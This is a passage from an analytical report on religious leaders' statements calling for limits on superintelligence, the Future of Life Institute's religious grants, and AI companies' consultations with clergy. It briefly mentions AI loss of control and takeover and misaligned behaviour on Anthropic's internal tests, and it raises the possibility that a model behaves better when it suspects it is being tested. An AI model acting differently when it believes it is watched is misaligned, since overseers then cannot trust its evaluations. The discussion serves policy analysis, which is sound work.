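| Appeal to Leo XIV | "Building uncontrollable systems" must be illegal; superintelligence must wait for scientific consensus and "clear and broad public consent" | Prohibition on uncontrollable AI; conditional prohibition on superintelligence | Governments, through a treaty, and developers |
| Statement on Superintelligence | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" | Conditional prohibition | Nobody named |
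| Joint Statement | AI must remain "under human control"; no superintelligence "until we agree it is safe, controllable" and publicly desired | Duty of human control; conditional moral red line | Companies, governments and people of faith |
| G20 Interfaith Forum draft | AI should serve people while "always remaining a tool"; "Ban the development of AI autonomous weapons" | General principles with a few specific prohibitions | G20 governments and religious communities |

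### What a laboratory would have to cancel

Suppose an AI laboratory plans to do four things tomorrow: start training a larger general model, have a team of AI agents start designing that model's successor, sell a hospital a system that decides who gets the last intensive-care beds, and release a companion chatbot for teenagers. None of the four texts has legal force, so the laboratory can do all of this. Which plans would each text prohibit if a government enacted it word for word?

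The Statement on Superintelligence would allow the hospital system and the chatbot, and probably the training run too. Its organisers describe superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The laboratory could say that it does not expect its next model to do this. It would probably be right, though nobody can be sure in advance what abilities a training run will produce.

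In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reads the sentence as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. He expected a reasonable version to barely affect AI development for the next few years. The agents designing a successor are a harder case. Clarke reports that AI developers and corporate leaders warned in their July 2026 appeal that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. If they are right, Mowshowitz's test might already rule out the laboratory's second plan.

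The appeal to Leo would stop much more. It bars AI from making life-or-death decisions, including in healthcare, so the laboratory could sell the hospital system only if doctors made the decisions. Read literally, this principle would also ban driverless cars, which sometimes have to choose between braking and swerving when lives are at stake. The chatbot would need independent testing before release, and the appeal lists addiction and delusion among the harms that designers must avoid. The appeal also bans uncontrollable systems at any level of ability, so the laboratory would have to show that people could still control its agents, even if they were less than superintelligent.

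The Joint Statement calls for outside evaluation of AI systems, protection for children, and vigilance so that AI never replaces human relationships. An AI companion for lonely teenagers would have trouble meeting the last of these. The Joint Statement defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, so its red line could apply earlier than the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. A model that outperformed everyone at two-thirds of such tasks but failed badly at the rest would cross the Joint Statement's red line, but it would not fit the description of superintelligence that accompanies the other statement.

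The G20 draft would allow the training run and the agents, provided the company accepted legal responsibility for what they did. The company could not release the chatbot widely until it had verified that the chatbot was safe and beneficial for young people. This requirement applies to "any AI system", so the hospital software would need the same check, which was probably unintended.

### Is the breadth bought with vagueness?

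A critic could say that such varied people signed the Statement on Superintelligence only because it leaves the difficult questions open. The signers' comments, which Hardin collected, support this. Bengio wants to learn how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Moore calls creating it "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and "completely unnecessary". Kim warns against racing to build it "without clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests that he might accept it if such parameters existed. Russell says the proposal is not a ban, while Tegmark said at the same launch that experts "want to ban it".

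The signatories agree about what should happen now, which is probably the agreement that matters most, but they may not agree later. If most scientists someday said they could control superintelligence, Bengio might want to go ahead, but Moore presumably would not.

The conditions are also loose. The signers do not say which scientists count, how many must agree, or whether the public in question is American, Chinese or everyone. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. That suggests buy-in is missing today, but it doesn't establish what level would be enough. Tegmark overstated the poll when he said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported the status quo of unregulated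 development, but someone can dislike the status quo without opposing the race.

The September appeal requires consensus that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, while the October statement requires consensus that it *will* be. The difference could matter if scientists agreed that a safe method exists but doubted that a company in a hurry would use it. The October condition would then keep the prohibition in place, while the September condition might not.

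Supporters reply that a short statement has a different purpose from a bill. The organisers say they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Mowshowitz agrees that this is worth doing even without a specific policy. A senator who privately fears superintelligence may stay silent until he learns that many others fear it too, and a sentence that everyone can sign can help show him that.

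Kim (2026) similarly defends the Joint Statement in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*. He writes that a statement "is only a beginning" and that the Rome meeting supplied a "moral vocabulary" for later work. This would be a good answer if the later work had made the red line more precise. The group met again in Athens on 26 May 2026 (Gong, 2026, *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility*). According to the National Association of Evangelicals, the participants reaffirmed the five principles and launched Moral Compass, a programme to bring religious and technical people together, train faith leaders and measure how well AI systems fit ethical and religious values.

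This testing builds on a project Gong presented in Rome, in which four religious universities would test how accurately chatbots portray faith. Tyler Deaton, the founder of the American Security Foundation, told Deseret News that many current models would get an F. Such grades could help believers choose a chatbot, but they would not measure whether people can control a model.

Kim, who has signed a call for a prohibition, also writes that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". These positions seem to conflict, but he could answer that a prohibition on superintelligence alone would work roughly like a guardrail, since it would block one danger and leave other AI development open.

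The September appeal shows that a varied group can agree on something more specific. Its eleven principles cover both Birhane's concerns about bias and Tegmark's about extinction, and the drafters still asked for a treaty with enforcement. But only 21 people had to agree. A group of 71,000 that included Steve Bannon would probably not accept the appeal's principles on border control and ecological responsibility.

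### Do the signatures commit any congregation?

None of the signatures described here commits a denomination, and no church assembly or bishops' conference appears as a party to any of the four texts. Torjesen's signature commits BioLogos, an organisation without congregations.

Publicity can make an individual's signature look like an institution's endorsement. The headline of Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* identifies Benanti by his connection with the pope, and a hurried reader might conclude that the pope agreed. Deseret News describes the roughly 40 participants in Rome as coming from religions and organisations that represent more than 2 billion people, but most of those people are Catholics, and the Catholic Church did not sign.

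The G20 draft has a related problem. Richardson acknowledges that some of the traditions she covers have made no formal statement on AI, so she relies on individual members. Some of her other sources have even weaker ties to the traditions. Her section on Hindu concerns relies on the declaration from an AI summit that India hosted, and her section on Shinto draws mainly on Audrey Tang, who is known for her work as Taiwan's digital minister, not as a Shinto authority.

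The coalition is also smaller than a list of its texts suggests, because the same few people keep signing them. Benanti coordinated the September appeal, signed the October statement and helped open the Rome summit. Moore and Kim signed both October texts. Both later endorsed a further set of principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*.

Tim Schultz of the First Amendment Partnership, who attended the Rome summit, said that in his experience multifaith statements have "a disproportionate influence". He gave no example, but the claim is plausible where politicians see clergy as a guide to what their voters think. Deaton asked participants to go home and talk to the legal and policy experts in their denominations, and a rabbi at the summit expected them to take the subject back to "pulpits and classrooms". If they did, their congregations may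 know more about AI, but that doesn't mean they support a prohibition.

A signature can also be evidence about the signer, even when it binds nobody else. Moore risked his standing with Trump by publicly supporting a prohibition that the administration did not want to impose, so he had more to lose than a retired professor who signed the same statement.

Some religious organisations have since endorsed, in their own names, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the set of principles that Moore and Kim endorsed. They include Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA are also endorsers. Richardson summarises the declaration's aims as keeping humans in charge, preventing concentrated AI power, protecting human agency and holding companies accountable. An organisation's endorsement is harder to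 disown than its president's, but it does not bind the churches whose leaders belong to the organisation.

### Responses from the pope, governments and companies

Leo, the first addressee of the September appeal, has not adopted its central demand. In his encyclical eight months later, he objects, as the drafters did, to AI monopolies, arms races and lethal decisions by machines, but he does not call for a prohibition. This overlap is weak evidence that the appeal influenced him, because the Holy See had opposed autonomous weapons for years before Benanti's group met.

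No government has enacted the prohibition. The White House accord of September 2026 does not commit the companies that signed it to wait for scientific consensus or public consent. The developers' appeal of July 2026 is closer to what the religious signers want, because it came from people inside the industry who fear losing control, but there is no good evidence that any of the four texts prompted the appeal.

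Governments have been reluctant to sign even milder religious statements on AI. In 2025 the Article 18 Alliance, a group of 38 countries that promotes freedom of religion, issued a statement asking governments and technology companies to prevent the use of AI against vulnerable communities. According to Richardson, only 12 members signed it, and the United States did not.

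## How AI safety organisations recruit religious allies

William Jones, who helped write the G20 draft, leads the Future of Life Institute's work with religions. He received an English degree from Cambridge in 2021, according to EIN Presswire's June 2026 press release *Religious Leaders and AI Experts Launch Summer Series*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, speaks at some of the same events. No other AI safety organisation seems to run a religious programme this large.

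### Two reasons for approaching believers

In public, the Future of Life Institute appeals to fairness, arguing that most people are religious but seldom heard on AI. It adds that the people with power over AI either reject the idea of God or hope to build one, and that "extremely unrepresentative beliefs" are therefore guiding momentous decisions about the future of life.

If religious people deserve more of a say because there are so many of them, they deserve it whatever they conclude, so this argument supports less than the institute wants. A bishop who wants AGI as soon as possible because it might cure malaria has as good a claim to be heard as one who wants nobody to build it.

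The Future of Life Institute also has a political reason for recruiting religious groups. In 2025 it opened a grant programme for them and for trade unions, parents and others. *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, the institute's description of the programme, argues that many lawmakers understand the risks of AI but doubt that voters are worried, so they feel too little pressure to act against the wishes of a powerful industry. Organised groups could supply that pressure. For this purpose, a religion's weekly meetings and its leaders' familiarity to politicians matter more than its wisdom.

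### The money

The 2025 programme offered up to $5 million in total. Two of its 14 recipients are religious projects, one of which surveys Buddhist groups to find out which might take up AI safety.

A second programme was for religious projects only. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* set a deadline of 2 February 2026 and offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000, up to $1.5 million in total. One of its two streams paid for educating and engaging a particular religious group, for example by teaching rabbis about AI. The other paid for outreach among ordinary believers, to help them organise and express their views. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying or supporting political candidates.

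The institute chose 16 projects and published a short summary of each, but not the grant amounts. If it stayed within its spending ceiling, the average grant was at most about $94,000. Eleven of the projects are Christian, counting the Latter-day Saints, and a twelfth works with both Christians and Muslims. Two are Muslim, one is Hindu and one is Reform Jewish. Christians make up less than a third of humanity, so the grants do less than they could to correct the imbalance the institute complains about. The project with the widest potential reach belongs to a network of around 350 churches in over 120 countries, a description that fits the World Council of Churches. The network plans to agree on red lines for AI and use them to influence global rules.

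### What the meetings produced

In October 2024 Tegmark and Jones attended the Builders AI Forum at the Vatican. Tegmark told a panel that the Catholic Church should draw a clear line between AI tools that help people and the "hubristic pursuit" of a digital god that people could fail to control. The institute reports no joint text from the forum, and the visit probably mattered most as an introduction. Tegmark returned to the Vatican eleven months later for the working group that wrote the appeal to Leo XIV, and by October 2026 the institute was helping a papal academy organise a meeting.

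In November 2024, Jones helped organise three days of talks in Abuja between the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim umbrella body. The participants agreed that religious leaders should take the lead in deciding Nigeria's direction on AI, including through education and governance. They issued a communiqué, which two national newspapers, the Nigerian Tribune and Vanguard, covered. According to the institute's account, the participants did not ask for any limit on AGI, which suggests that they were thinking mainly about their own country.

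The All Africa Conference of Churches brought 25 bishops and archbishops to Nairobi in July 2025, with the institute's support. Jones led sessions on how the race to AGI threatens African culture and society, and on what church leaders could do about it. The institute does not mention any resolution from the meeting. It has since funded an African project that trains Christian and Muslim leaders to respond to AI in their own settings, but it does not say whether the project resulted from the Nairobi meeting.

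The institute gained access to Indian politicians through the All World Gayatri Parivar, a Hindu movement. In September 2025 the two hosted a preliminary event for the Indian government's 2026 AI summit in the Hindu pilgrimage city of Haridwar, in northern India. The guests included the speaker of the lower house of parliament, the state's governor and chief minister, and the head of the national AI programme. They met Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute. Few safety groups could have assembled such guests without a religious host. The Indian press covered the event, but the institute reports no promises from officials.

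One of the 16 later projects will try to write a consensus statement on AI from Hinduism and wider Indian spirituality. That would fill a gap in the G20 draft's account of Hindu concerns.

The November 2025 meeting in Salt Lake City left behind the most durable organisation. Latter-day Saint scholars, technologists and leaders, including the apostle Gerrit Gong, discussed how their theology bears on the risks of AI. Jones gave only the welcome. Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative, ran the event, and the Future of Life Institute's notice *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records a grant of $174,000 to support it. The initiative is also to hold a conference, work towards a "Magna Carta of AI" and start a multifaith AI council in Utah, though neither the meeting nor these plans commit the Church itself.

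These descriptions come from the institute, which has reason to present its work well. Even so, it claims only a communiqué, an appeal, some press coverage and several new projects. It does not claim that any meeting changed a law or a company's plans.

### One grant from start to finish

The other religious project in the 2025 programme came from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank, which applied with AI and Faith, a network of technologists, scholars and clergy that began in Seattle. Jones had already led one of the network's workshops, at the Museum of the Bible in Washington in July 2024. The Future of Life Institute's notice *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) lists a grant of $242,981. It doesn't name the project, but the recipient and date match this one.

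In October 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and the organisation AI and Faith announced plans to write courses for non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques near San Francisco and Seattle (*IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*, 2025). They chose these places because they have large religious communities close to the technology industry. They reasoned that many clergy want to talk about AI and have the trust of their congregations but lack good material.

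A steering committee followed in March 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) announces thirteen experts but lists fifteen. They include Brian Patrick Green, the Catholic ethicist who supported the AI leaders' calls for a slowdown; Jawad Khaki of the IMAN Center, which became one of the pilot sites; and Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk. All members took part as individuals.

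In June 2026 Jones's team convened a two-day discussion of the pope's encyclical in Washington, and two IST staff members flew in to attend. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes faith leaders who felt lonely and were tempted to turn to artificial companions themselves. The guests did not all agree. Vish, a Christian, and Khan, a Muslim, both liked the encyclical's call for "digital sobriety", or restraint in using technology, but objected that it makes AI sound like a matter of personal choice when AI also needs national and global policy.

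The pilots came after that meeting, and the finished courses were online by early November. The project's website, AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, thanks eight local partners but names only seven. Three are Christian groups in Pasadena, and one is a church in San Jose. The Muslim hosts were a mosque in Oakland, Zaytuna College in Berkeley and the IMAN Center near Seattle.

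Each course has five units that combine technical basics with theology. The planned themes were knowledge and truth, accountability and justice, and the safety of fast-moving technology. Under safety, IST promised to cover control and alignment, as well as the danger of placing "undue hope in systems we do not fully understand". Christian groups get a study guide and videos that work through ethical questions using Scripture, and Muslim groups get a handbook and slides. The Christian course takes five to ten hours, and the Muslim course takes seven and a half to ten.

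In the last unit, participants decide how to act on what they have learned. The website tells organisers to expect members to reach different decisions, and encourages members to discuss AI at home, in their communities and with policymakers. At the launch, the partners promised a civic engagement hub that would point people to public consultations. The hub is not among the main sections of the finished website, so a group that wants to influence policy may have to work out how to do so on its own.

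The partners used feedback from the pilots to set the length of the sessions, but they do not seem to have published an evaluation. That is a weakness, because the Future of Life Institute had asked applicants for "measurable metrics for success". For a simple evaluation, the partners could test participants' understanding of AI before and after the course, and ask them six months later whether they had written to a legislator or spoken at a hearing. They could compare the results with those of congregations still waiting to start. Without an evaluation, the only known result of the grant is two free courses, at a cost of about $30,000 for each pilot partner. The cost per group will fall if many other congregations use the materials.

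### Other funders and other aims

AI and Faith was teaching congregations years before it received this grant. Its *Digital Curriculum for Faith Congregations Launched* describes a first class in August 2020, when several dozen people joined a video session with a Presbyterian church in Seattle to learn the basics of AI and how doctors and others were using it against COVID-19.

Religious institutions also fund such work themselves. The University of Notre Dame, which is Catholic, awarded more than $800,000 to 12 organisations to explore the ethical and spiritual implications of AI, as Heinzekehr reports in *Institute for Ethics and the Common Good awards*. More than 160 organisations applied, so demand for this work doesn't depend on AI safety advocates.

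Many of the other projects have little to do with loss of control. The AI Christian Alliance and the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion ran a pilot with churches, and their guidance encourages using AI agents to plan events and summarise meetings, according to Evangelical Focus' *Artificial Intelligence is not just another resource*. Their main worry is that churches will adopt AI without discussing it first. Several religious universities test how chatbots treat faith. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* reports that models consistently steered people who asked about conversion towards some religions and away from others. The universities also found that only 0.2 percent of more than 12,000 papers on bias in AI dealt with religion.

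The Buddhism & AI Initiative is closer to the Future of Life Institute in origin. Its co-founder Chris Scammell was chief operating officer of Conjecture, an AI safety company. In the press release for a webinar series that Jones also joined, Scammell called the rapid acceleration of AI "a spiritual matter" and said the technology threatens human attention and intention. His conclusion about the pace of development is similar to that of safety researchers, though few of them would put it that way.

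### What surveys show about believers

Hopes for a religious majority in favour of caution depend partly on what believers think, and the evidence on this is poor. In the Barna Group's study, Christians seem much more relaxed about AI than the worried churchgoers in the survey that Baptist Press reported. Fifty-six percent told Barna that AI helps bring contentment in life. Barna concluded that Christians' willingness to use AI is "running ahead of settled conviction" about its place in a life of faith. The Lion's report on the study gives no sample size, interview dates or comparison with people of other religions or none.

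Survey results on AI and faith depend heavily on the question. When the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 about several possible roles for AI, 73 percent said it should play no part in advising people about their faith in God. Nearly half of the Christians Barna surveyed were willing to let AI help them grow spiritually. These findings can be compatible, because a person can welcome an app that plans her Bible reading and still not want a chatbot's opinion on whether God exists.

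One set of experiments suggests that religion makes people more open to AI. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reminded some participants of God and then offered them recommendations from a person or an algorithm, on matters from films to investment funds. These participants were more willing to consider the algorithm's recommendations than those who had not been reminded. Karataş and Cutright's explanation is that thoughts of God make people feel small and remind them that humans make mistakes. Psychologists have often failed to repeat experiments that rely on such reminders, so this result may not hold up. If it does, some believers may trust machines more than their religious leaders would like.

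None of these surveys shows whether believers differ from others of the same age, party and education, so none can establish that faith itself makes people more cautious about AI. Suppose that 60 percent of older people and 40 percent of younger people fear advanced AI, whatever their religion. If 70 percent of churchgoers are older but only 30 percent of non-believers are, then 54 percent of churchgoers and 46 percent of non-believers will fear it. A pollster would find an eight-point gap even though religion had no effect. Differences between religious groups could likewise reflect party, because white evangelicals mostly vote Republican and Black Protestants mostly vote Democratic.

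### Does the institute write the message?

A sceptic could say that the institute pays religious people to repeat what it already believes, and the terms of its religious grants give this some support. Applicants had to name red lines for AI, and the institute gave as examples the letter by Moore and Rodriguez to Trump and the appeal to Leo XIV, both of which oppose uncontrollable machines. It also referred applicants to its own position on AI so that they could "assess alignment". One suggested topic, the wish of technology leaders to "create an AI god or make gods of men", was worded in a way that is unlikely to encourage neutral study.

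Some of the grant winners had evidently already reached their conclusion. New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, will hold an event in Washington to "unite Catholics opposed to inhuman powerful AI". The institute pays only the first year of a longer grant upfront and decides later about the rest, so grantees who changed their minds would have reason to worry about their funding. *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects*, a listing on an effective altruism website, filed the grants under "Building effective altruism". The website may have chosen that label without asking the institute, but a pastor who saw it could feel used.

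There is also good evidence that religious partners decide for themselves what to say. The institute told applicants that each group must choose its own red lines. A project at Wheaton, an evangelical college, will teach pastors about the spiritual and psychological dangers of AI companions. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, will discuss theologically sound uses of AI. Orthodox scholars from several countries will study how AI affects children and families. Churches would raise these subjects without prompting from safety advocates.

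The concerns that recur in religious statements on AI also differ from the institute's. *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm*, an article in Public Square Magazine, compares such statements and finds them strikingly similar. It lists war, unfair advantages for countries that have AI, harm to young people, and threats to privacy and religious freedom, but not loss of control. Many religious groups evidently already had their own agenda, and the institute is trying to add to it.

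The sceptic's charge is therefore too strong, but a funder can shape a debate without dictating what anyone says, by choosing people who already lean towards its view and helping them to be heard. None of the 16 summaries describes a project that aims to defend building AGI, and a believer who wanted to make that case would have had little hope of a grant. Religious leaders who take the money may be sincere, but a senator who takes them for a representative sample will be misled about religious opinion. The institute does publish its grants, and the IST project's website names its funder, so a congregation can find out who paid for the course.

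Two of the funded projects should provide a better test. A coalition of Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa plans a declaration on AI, and the network of 350 churches plans to set out red lines. Both groups have their own beliefs and constituencies, and many of their members live in countries that build no advanced AI and may want more access to it. If the groups demand a fairer share of the technology as firmly as they demand control over it, the institute will have funded advocacy it did not plan.

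## AI companies that seek advice from religious leaders

AI companies have also approached religious leaders, usually for help deciding how their models should behave. Safety advocates want clergy to help decide whether and how fast anyone should build more powerful AI. The difference matters because a priest could persuade a company to make its chatbot more honest with grieving users without delaying its next model.

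### The Minerva Dialogues

The oldest of these contacts, the annual Minerva Dialogues, is named after a Dominican church in Rome. Religion Watch's *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, traces the dialogues to 2016, when the Vatican invited prominent technologists to discuss AI ethics. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Tim Cook of Apple and Eric Schmidt of Google visited the Vatican that year. According to *Pope Leo Warns Of Risks of AI*, Bishop Paul Tighe helped organise the dialogues, which at first dealt mainly with the promise of digital technology and later with its dangers.

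The participants meet in private, so the best public evidence of their agenda is Pope Francis's *Address to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023). Francis asked them to make human dignity "the key criterion" for judging new technologies. He worried about inequality and about the use of algorithms to hold people's past behaviour against them. He did not ask anyone to slow AI development, although the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that same month asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months.

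Because these talks are private, executives can admit doubts that their lawyers would never let them publish, but outsiders can't tell whether the participants discussed slowing development or whether the talks changed any decision. Elias Wachtel of The Atlantic suggested that such exchanges could help Silicon Valley's leaders repair their "dismal reputation", a benefit they would get even if they ignored the advice.

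### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, has worked with religious leaders on extremism, human trafficking and child protection since 2018, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. On 30 April 2026, it held the first roundtable of its Faith-AI Covenant in New York with Precognition, a firm led by Baroness Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who became a British minister. The alliance's 2026 release lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the participants, along with Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist and Baha'i organisations. Shields told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that she eventually wants companies to abide by a "set of norms or principles".

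The organisers planned six more meetings for 2026, in Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris, Singapore and finally Abu Dhabi, but they have fallen behind. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services sent representatives to the Paris meeting on 26 June, where Anthropic led a session on advanced AI systems (Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities' *Faith-AI Covenant Paris Roundtable Explores Human Dignity, Trust and Resilience* (2026)). The Nairobi meeting on 13 October was the third, so those in Beijing, Bengaluru and Singapore had not yet taken place. WAM's *Faith-AI Covenant Nairobi Roundtable addresses human dignity, youth resilience, African voices* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency, puts the Abu Dhabi meeting in 2027. By December 2026 the organisers did not seem to have published a draft of the covenant.

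Participants in Nairobi discussed children's emotional development and AI tools that can translate extremist recruitment material into Swahili and Somali. The Standard's opinion piece *Why faith leaders must be at the table shaping African values* adds that mainstream models poorly represent African traditional religions. However, WAM mentions only Christian, Muslim and interfaith networks among the religious participants. WAM's Arabic report names IBM's African research arm and several smaller technology organisations, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

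None of the published agendas includes a session on whether companies should build more powerful AI, or how quickly. In Paris, Shields said that the defining challenge is "strengthening society's capacity to adapt", not just building more capable systems. This assumes that companies will keep building them. The organisers also present the United Arab Emirates as a model for combining "ambitious investment in artificial intelligence" with religious moderation, so they are unlikely to call for less investment when the process ends in Abu Dhabi.

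### Anthropic's religious readers

Anthropic has published more about its religious consultations than its competitors have. The consultations began with a long document it calls Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training and which describes the character and values it wants its model to have. When the company released the document on 21 January 2026, Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outside reviewers, Tighe and Brendan McGuire, were Catholic clergy. McGuire is a Californian parish priest with a degree in computer science and mathematics. The version on Anthropic's website lists seventeen outside commenters, including the Catholic ethicist Brian Patrick Green.

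National Catholic Reporter writes that these three contributed to the drafting. Anthropic credits them only with detailed feedback or discussion, names its own employees as the main authors, and does not attribute any passage to a religious reader.

Their influence is most likely to appear in the constitution's preference for good character over fixed rules, which resembles the Catholic tradition of virtue ethics. But Tighe doesn't claim credit for it. He told Taboada Castillo (2026), in *Is AI Claude christian?*, that Anthropic's staff had taken a very utilitarian approach, judging actions by their results, and had tried to impose rules on Claude. He said they had concluded "on their own" that rules were not enough.

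Anthropic departs from the Vatican's position on the status of AI. Tighe co-signed *Antiqua et Nova*, which says people should use AI only as a tool and never misrepresent it as a person. In the constitution, Anthropic treats it as an open question whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and apologises for any unnecessary harm it may be doing to Claude if so. Either Tighe didn't press the point or Anthropic didn't accept it.

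In late March 2026 Anthropic met with about 15 Christian thinkers, and a month later with members of other traditions, including Jews, Hindus and Sikhs, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Gizmodo, citing The Washington Post, reports that the Christians discussed whether Claude could be a "child of God". One participant told the Post that some employees didn't want to rule out that they were creating something they owed moral duties to, while others found that way of thinking unhelpful (beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude's Spiritual Development*). Green recalled that everyone at his meeting listened with interest, but that there was also "a question of what do we do with this information".

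Anthropic describes one practical result in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had told its staff that a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. The company then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often called the tool just before consequential actions. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process, the company saw "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests.

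This is promising, because a model that misbehaves less when it works alone would be safer as well as more polite. But Anthropic published no figures, and it doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder rather than from pausing to reflect. It could test this by comparing the tool with one that makes Claude pause and then returns neutral text. A reminder about ethics might also make the model suspect it is being tested and so behave better. Anthropic doesn't say whether the scholars were religious, so clergy may not have contributed even to this result.

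The accounts of these contacts mention the speed of AI development once. According to Catholic Review, McGuire said Anthropic's staff had asked for the Vatican's help in convening the industry because it "was going so fast down this road". The pace evidently troubled them, but McGuire doesn't say they asked the Church whether to slow down. In the constitution, Anthropic concedes that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It describes its strategy as a bet that taking part in AI development is better than abstaining. The company had already made that bet when the religious readers advised it on how Claude should behave.

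### Olah's speech at the Vatican

Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who had sought out Tighe, spoke at the presentation of Leo XIV's encyclical on 25 May 2026. He began by admitting that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed commercial pressure, the wish to stay at the research frontier, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He therefore asked for informed critics who would tell the laboratories when they were failing (Olah, 2026, *Address by Christopher Olah*).

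He then named three questions on which he wanted the Church's help:

- **The global poor.** AI may replace human labour on a very large scale, while a few wealthy countries control its development. Olah said that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains globally.
- **Human flourishing.** Parents worry about their children's minds and workers about their jobs, and he did not think a laboratory could tell them what a good life with AI would look like.
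- **The nature of AI models.** His researchers find internal states in them that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this means.

Loss of control is not on the list, although Anthropic's constitution counts a global takeover by AI among the worst possible outcomes. Olah also said nothing about the pace of development. He said that leaders across many traditions share a conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". Despite the "if", he spoke only about making it go well, not about whether it should come. In Taboada Castillo's version of the speech, Olah also asks critics to "insist on safety", but those words are missing from the text on the Vatican's site.

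He was unusually candid for an executive about incentives, and those incentives were strong. Fortune (2026) reported nine days later that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. He asked for critics, but he did not offer them access to unreleased models or the power to delay a release.

Some people feared that AI companies were influencing religious leaders. Saunders points out in *AIPolitics 17* that Leo's description of AI as "cultivated" more than "built" closely matches the language of Olah's research, though he concedes that he has no documentary evidence that Anthropic shaped the encyclical. Vatican officials declined to say who had contributed to the encyclical, according to *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026).

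### The other companies

A company's religious outreach is easier to assess if the company names its advisers and explains what it did with their advice. All six companies below have disclosed little about either, though some have disclosed more than others.

| Company | Known religious contacts | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three named Catholic readers; talks with more than 15 groups, mostly unnamed; Covenant meetings in New York and Paris | An experimental reminder tool |
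| OpenAI | Covenant meetings in New York and Paris | None |
| Google | Covenant meeting in Paris; meetings with the Vatican | None |
| Amazon | Covenant meeting in Paris; meetings with the Vatican | None |
| Microsoft | The Rome Call and regular contact with the Vatican | A fellowship that helps to test models in several languages |
| Meta | Meetings with the Vatican | None |

The evidence for the Vatican meetings of Google, Amazon and Meta comes from a single sentence in the Associated Press report that Business Standard carried in October. A company can act on advice without announcing it, so "none" in the table does not prove that nothing happened. Taylor Black, a Microsoft AI executive, directs an AI institute at the Catholic University of America, and Paolo Carozza, a scholar of Catholic social thought, chairs Meta's Oversight Board, which is independent of the company. Neither man's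 position shows whether a religious adviser changed a product.

There is no public evidence that religious advice led any of the six companies to delay or cancel a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September, but nothing connects his appeal to the company's meetings with clergy.

### Whether to build it at all

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that people who discuss moral AI assume these systems will be built and consider only how to make them good. "We need to question whether we want to be building these things at all," Baker told the Associated Press. The agendas of the company meetings largely omit that question. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called the outreach a distraction "at best".

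Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's liaison to American religious groups, said that "there's some aspect of PR to it". He added that the companies were belatedly recognising a moral obligation and that some of their people were asking sincerely. He also defended Olah's presence at the Vatican, saying that it was no more an endorsement than a papal audience with a head of state.

Shields answers that regulation "can't keep up with this", so faith leaders need to speak directly to the people building AI, and she says "most of them" want to do it right. This is a good reason to talk to companies, but a weaker reason to rely on a voluntary covenant, which would have the least effect on developers who don't want to do it right. Faith leaders could also ask the companies to wait until regulators catch up.

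Green rejects the charge of ethics washing because he believes religious thinkers would quickly notice insincerity. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives are sincere, and would rather judge what they do and what their business rewards. Véliz's approach is better because sincere people can still build something dangerous. But advising a company need not stop anyone from answering Baker's question. Green advised Anthropic on Claude's character and later supported the AI leaders' calls for a slowdown.

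### One question with several religious answers

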